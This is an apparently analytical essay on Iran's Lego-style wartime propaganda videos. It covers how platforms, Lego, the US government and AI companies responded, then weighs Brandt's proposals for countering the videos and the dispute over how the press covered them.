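TikTok left Explosive Media's account up at least through mid-April. The Lego-style videos had most of their measured views on that platform. RRM Canada found that platforms often removed individual videos for breaking their terms of service, but it didn't say which platforms or which terms. Instagram blocked the group's account for several hours on 9 April and then restored it. "Look, we survived the ban," the group told its followers. Meta, which owns Instagram, didn't answer AFP's questions about the block.

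Meta has been much more open about fake accounts. According to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), it removes networks whose operators use false identities to mislead people about who they are, "no matter what they post". It had removed 41 networks from Iran since it began reporting, more than from any country except Russia. The rule against false identities bars an Iranian from calling Trump a loser while pretending to live in Atlanta, but it doesn't stop an Iranian embassy from doing so under its own name.

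Meta disrupted an Iran-linked network of 31 Instagram and four Facebook accounts whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). They posted memes against Republicans and about immigration and the Palestinians, some of them made with AI. About 79,400 people followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators also proposed joint projects to politicians and news outlets, but nobody accepted. Meta rated the network's reach "moderate", which is unusually high for a state-backed campaign. Earlier, in March, Meta had announced that it had removed another Iranian network that used invented grassroots media brands, The Record reported.

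### Lego's silence

Lego declined to comment on the videos. *Toy company treads gingerly on Lego-style pro-Iran videos* (Combs, 2026) describes repeated attempts to reach the company by email, through its website and on LinkedIn. A public relations firm eventually replied, "There's no comment from the Lego Group."

Lego kept quiet about the Iranian videos. In 2020, when a Chinese state-affiliated outlet used similar figures to mock America's Covid response, the company told reporters that it had no part in the animation. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) guessed that Lego was silent this time because the war was so divisive. His colleague Max Meizlish wondered whether it was afraid of Iranian hackers.

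A lawsuit against a studio in Tehran would have been nearly useless, but Lego could have asked American platforms to take the videos down. The platforms would have had to decide whether the films were protected parody, and the dispute would have put the company's name in headlines about dead children and Epstein. Lego's silence may have been commercially sensible, even if it left some viewers unsure whether the company objected.

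### The US government

By the time the war began, the US government had closed or cut several offices that dealt with foreign influence. The FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused of helping to silence Americans. That August the director of national intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. According to Small Wars Journal, the State Department closure almost certainly made a unified response to Iran harder. American embassies in Bahrain, Indonesia and Azerbaijan reportedly sent cables asking Washington to be more proactive.

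At the end of March, Rubio signed a cable telling embassies and consulates to run campaigns against anti-American propaganda. Satter (2026) reported in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* that diplomats were to use X and work with the military's psychological operations units, which produce messages meant to influence foreign audiences. The cable covered foreign propaganda in general, not specifically Lego-style videos. Its five goals, which Lawfare quoted from The Guardian, were to counter hostile messages, widen access to information, expose adversaries' actions, promote local people who supported American interests and tell "America's story".

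FDD welcomed the instruction in *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026). Lawfare's article objected that the Pentagon's goals are very different from a diplomat's. Klonick (2026) focused on the choice of platform in *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*. The cable praised Elon Musk's X by name as an "innovative" tool, which Klonick thinks would have been unthinkable until recently. It also sent American diplomats to a network where Iran's embassies were already drawing huge audiences. There seems to be no public assessment of the resulting campaigns, and in May, Small Wars Journal still judged the American effort "much weaker" than Iran's.

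The White House mostly ignored the Iranian videos, which Lesser regretted, and commented largely on its own war clips. After Senator Tammy Duckworth, a wounded Iraq veteran, wrote that war was not a video game, a spokeswoman told Good Morning America that the "legacy media wants us to apologize" for the military's success. Steven Cheung, the communications director, called the clips "banger videos", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House's bombastic Iran war media blitz breaks from precedent, shocking critics*. Ignoring the Iranian videos had one advantage, whether or not anyone planned it, because far more people would have wanted to see a cartoon of the president crying over a taco if he had denounced it.

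### Exposure, sanctions and AI-company reports

Canada published its findings about Explosive Media's link to Saeed Jalili's circle. The group carried on, and at the end of November it still called itself independent. But the findings did give readers more information, because Gooya News reported them alongside the group's claim of independence and its own admission about its state customers.

The United States does not appear to have announced any sanctions or criminal charges naming the makers of the Lego-style videos. The autumn's sanctions had other targets. *Iran-related Designations* (2026), a list published on 23 November by OFAC, the Treasury Department's sanctions office, was part of an action against Iran's shadow banking. The Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* concerned people who sell Iran's oil abroad.

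AI companies reported on Iranian propaganda, but apparently not on Explosive Media. On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign it called "Bogus Bylines". The campaign used ChatGPT to support seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, and posted more once the war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). In September, Anthropic had reported nine influence cases worldwide, some of them Iranian. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Iran-linked users had used Anthropic's model Claude for influence campaigns, surveillance and research on US naval forces.

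These reports cover people who hid their identities, so they are useful against fake journalists but mostly irrelevant to an embassy that makes jokes under its own name.

### Why open ridicule is hard to counter

Exposure and sanctions work by taking something away from a propagandist, such as a false identity, a bank account or a visa. An Iranian embassy has no false identity to lose, and its government is already under heavy sanctions. Explosive Media did have state customers to hide, but its films did not become less funny when the BBC got it to admit that it had them.

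In her article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Brandt adds that humor "rewards underdogs", and the United States can't credibly claim to be one. A government that responds solemnly to a joke also risks looking afraid of it. Explosive Media exploited this when it asked, "Seriously! Are our LEGO-style animations actually violent?"

American law also limits what the government can do. Explosive Media, based in Tehran, probably has no First Amendment rights, but the Americans who watch and share its films do. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Sanctions law also largely exempts films and other informational material. Washington could make it harder to send money to Explosive Media, which was already asking for donations in Bitcoin and Solana, but it couldn't use sanctions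 to stop Americans from reposting its films.

Fact-checks and labels still help with the fabricated battle footage, but they can't refute a viewer's opinion of Trump.

### Brandt's proposals

Brandt made two main proposals in her New York Times essay and four in the CFR article, with some overlap between them.

In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, Brandt asks AI companies to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing some, so she is mainly asking for more reports on a steadier schedule. People running propaganda campaigns use the companies' models to debug code, draft promotional texts and write performance reviews boasting about their work, and only the companies can see this activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes stopping some operations before they had built an audience. Anthropic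 also found that most of the propaganda it caught drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state broadcasters, whose role can be identified without an AI company's help.

An AI company can see only how people use its own models, so no company's reports would cover a studio that runs a downloadable model on its own computers. Explosive Media has never said which tools it uses. Reporting on open satire would also require AI companies to judge political jokes. A critic quoted by WDBO, an American radio station, already objects that such companies make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. For example, it would have been a serious mistake to publish the prompts behind the Venom clip as a foreign threat, since its creator has no established tie to Iran. Companies could avoid much of this problem by reporting only deception and state-linked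 users, but their reports would then miss the most popular videos.

Brandt wants the government to track trolling campaigns in real time. A reply to a joke is no use three weeks later, and studies of the spring's content often took at least that long. But much of the material was American, so an agency tracking it would have come across the "Trump 2028" gasoline joke, the nurse in Milwaukee and millions of people who shared a video because they disliked the war. Fears of that kind of monitoring helped to get the old offices closed. A narrower version seems feasible. Researchers outside government followed about 100 to 150 official Iranian accounts without having to look at any private American's posts, and a government office could do the same every day.

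The Strategist also argues for tracking, because governments need to distinguish a coordinated campaign from real public feeling before they respond. Otherwise they may treat their own citizens as foreign agents.

**Witty public diplomacy.** The essay calls for American messages that are "clever, shareable and fluent" in the audience's culture. This is the only one of the six that responds directly to the jokes, but Brandt's own later article gives good reasons to doubt it. She explains there why humor is so difficult to counter with messaging, and she no longer includes humor in her list of four tasks.

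American diplomats would also struggle to reply with jokes, because the best replies to ridicule often concede the point, and no US embassy is going to joke about its president backing down. When the White House tried to be entertaining, veterans and military families complained that it trivialized combat, according to The Strategist. Even a good joke would show Iran's original to people who had missed it. Humor might work better on subjects other than American bombing, such as the Iranian theocracy's use of X to post jokes while blocking the platform at home.

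Brandt would disrupt covert networks through exposure, sanctions, cyber operations and platform enforcement. She cites US Cyber Command, which reportedly knocked a Russian troll farm offline for a few days around the 2018 midterm elections. The case for this is strong, because people who only pose as Texans online have no claim to be treated as Texans. Meta has already removed covert networks, and X has suspended most of the accounts that Clemson University researchers exposed.

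It is unclear how much this achieves. Those X accounts had limited reach, though The Jerusalem Post quoted the researchers' warning that they "could gain meaningful influence" if left alone. Networks also return under new names, and Brandt claims only that disruption buys time. An aggressive program would also lead to mistakes, since some of the accounts that outside researchers suspected of being Iranian posted the same things an angry American might.

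Brandt firmly opposes the United States running covert influence campaigns of its own. "We're not good at them," she writes, and the harm from exposure would probably outweigh anything they gained. Rubio's cable moves at least partway toward such campaigns with its plan to recruit local influencers, which the Guardian described as a way to make American-funded messages "feel locally organic". In her essay, Brandt praised the instinct behind the cable but did not mention the influencer plan.

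Publicizing Iran's repression would correct a real omission, because the videos leave out the killing of protesters. But the US government is bombing Iran and hasn't published its own findings on the Minab school, so to many people it will sound as if it is using the protesters to justify the war. Publicity could also change few minds at home, since most Americans already disliked Iran's government, and the blackout kept most Iranians from hearing anything. Independent Iranian journalists and human rights groups would be more believable, as long as Washington didn't turn them into its spokesmen.

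Brandt's last proposal is to restore American-funded broadcasters abroad and let them criticize the United States. She thinks honesty about America's failings would be persuasive because Iran's broadcasters can't do the same. In October, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL showed how such outlets can be useful when it investigated one of the "Bogus Bylines" journalists in Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*.

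Rebuilding would take years, and these broadcasters exist for foreign audiences. They could reach people in South Africa or India who followed Iran's embassies, but few Americans watching a rap video on TikTok. They would also need protection from the administration funding them, because the Trump administration spent 2025 trying to shut most of them down.

Together, the proposals are a reasonable way to counter covert propaganda and help America's reputation abroad. They would do little to counter the taco video, and it isn't obvious that a democracy should want a government program to do that.

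### The quarrel over press coverage

Some critics thought press coverage of the videos was part of the problem. HonestReporting accused The New Yorker of treating Explosive Media with "surprising deference". It complained that the magazine called the films slopaganda while praising them as innovative, and that it described the makers' motives as "pure". HonestReporting quotes only that one word, so its readers can't tell whether the magazine was endorsing the makers' motives or reporting how they see themselves. It also found New York magazine's article too admiring, and objected even to the BBC calling the creators "savvy". It approved only of CNBC's coverage, which presented the videos plainly as regime propaganda.

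Rothman's *The Economist Swoons over Iranian ‘Slopaganda’*, in National Review, criticized the British magazine for writing that a "murderous dictatorship appears to be winning the propaganda battle". Rothman points to Iran's wrecked air force and navy, and thinks Trump's critics were so eager to see the president humiliated that they settled for memes. In Rothman's view, the magazine's writers found the videos clever because the videos repeat what those writers already believe.

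The passages Rothman quotes can be read less harshly. The Economist mentioned the videos' antisemitism and conspiracy theories, and said that "all these nasties flit past your eyes so fast they are easy to miss". Rothman takes that as an excuse for people who enjoy the videos, but it can also be read as a warning that a viewer laughing at Trump may not notice the antisemitism. The Economist also calls Iran's government murderous and says it "whips women for showing their hair", so it has not been fooled by the regime. It may still have been too quick to say who was winning, since large audiences don't show that anyone was persuaded.

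The press had good reason to cover the videos at length, because they were a real development in the war. RTÉ's *How Iran turned Lego videos and social media memes into weapons* argues that they reveal much about how wartime propaganda has changed. Readers who have not been told why the videos are funny will not understand why their friends share them. Calling the videos skillful is also a factual judgment, and a reporter who left it out to avoid sounding impressed would give a worse account.

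Reporting also produced some of the best evidence against the makers. The BBC got Explosive Media to admit that it had state customers, an admission that an outlet refusing on principle to give propagandists a platform would not have obtained.

HonestReporting is nevertheless right that coverage can spread the propaganda it describes. RRM Canada found that reports by the BBC, CNN and The New York Times helped the videos go viral. Small Wars Journal noted that news stories often treated the videos as a novelty and passed on their main themes without showing them in full. Many people presumably watched the GB News clip on TikTok to see the toys, regardless of how it was labelled.

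The tone that critics complained about matters less than the information an article gives its readers. An admiring profile that explains who pays the studio, and that no evidence supports the story of Netanyahu's blackmail tapes, helps Iran less than a disapproving segment that plays the clip without context. The BBC did well by that test. The New Yorker made a real mistake in letting the group describe itself as "student-led" and independent.
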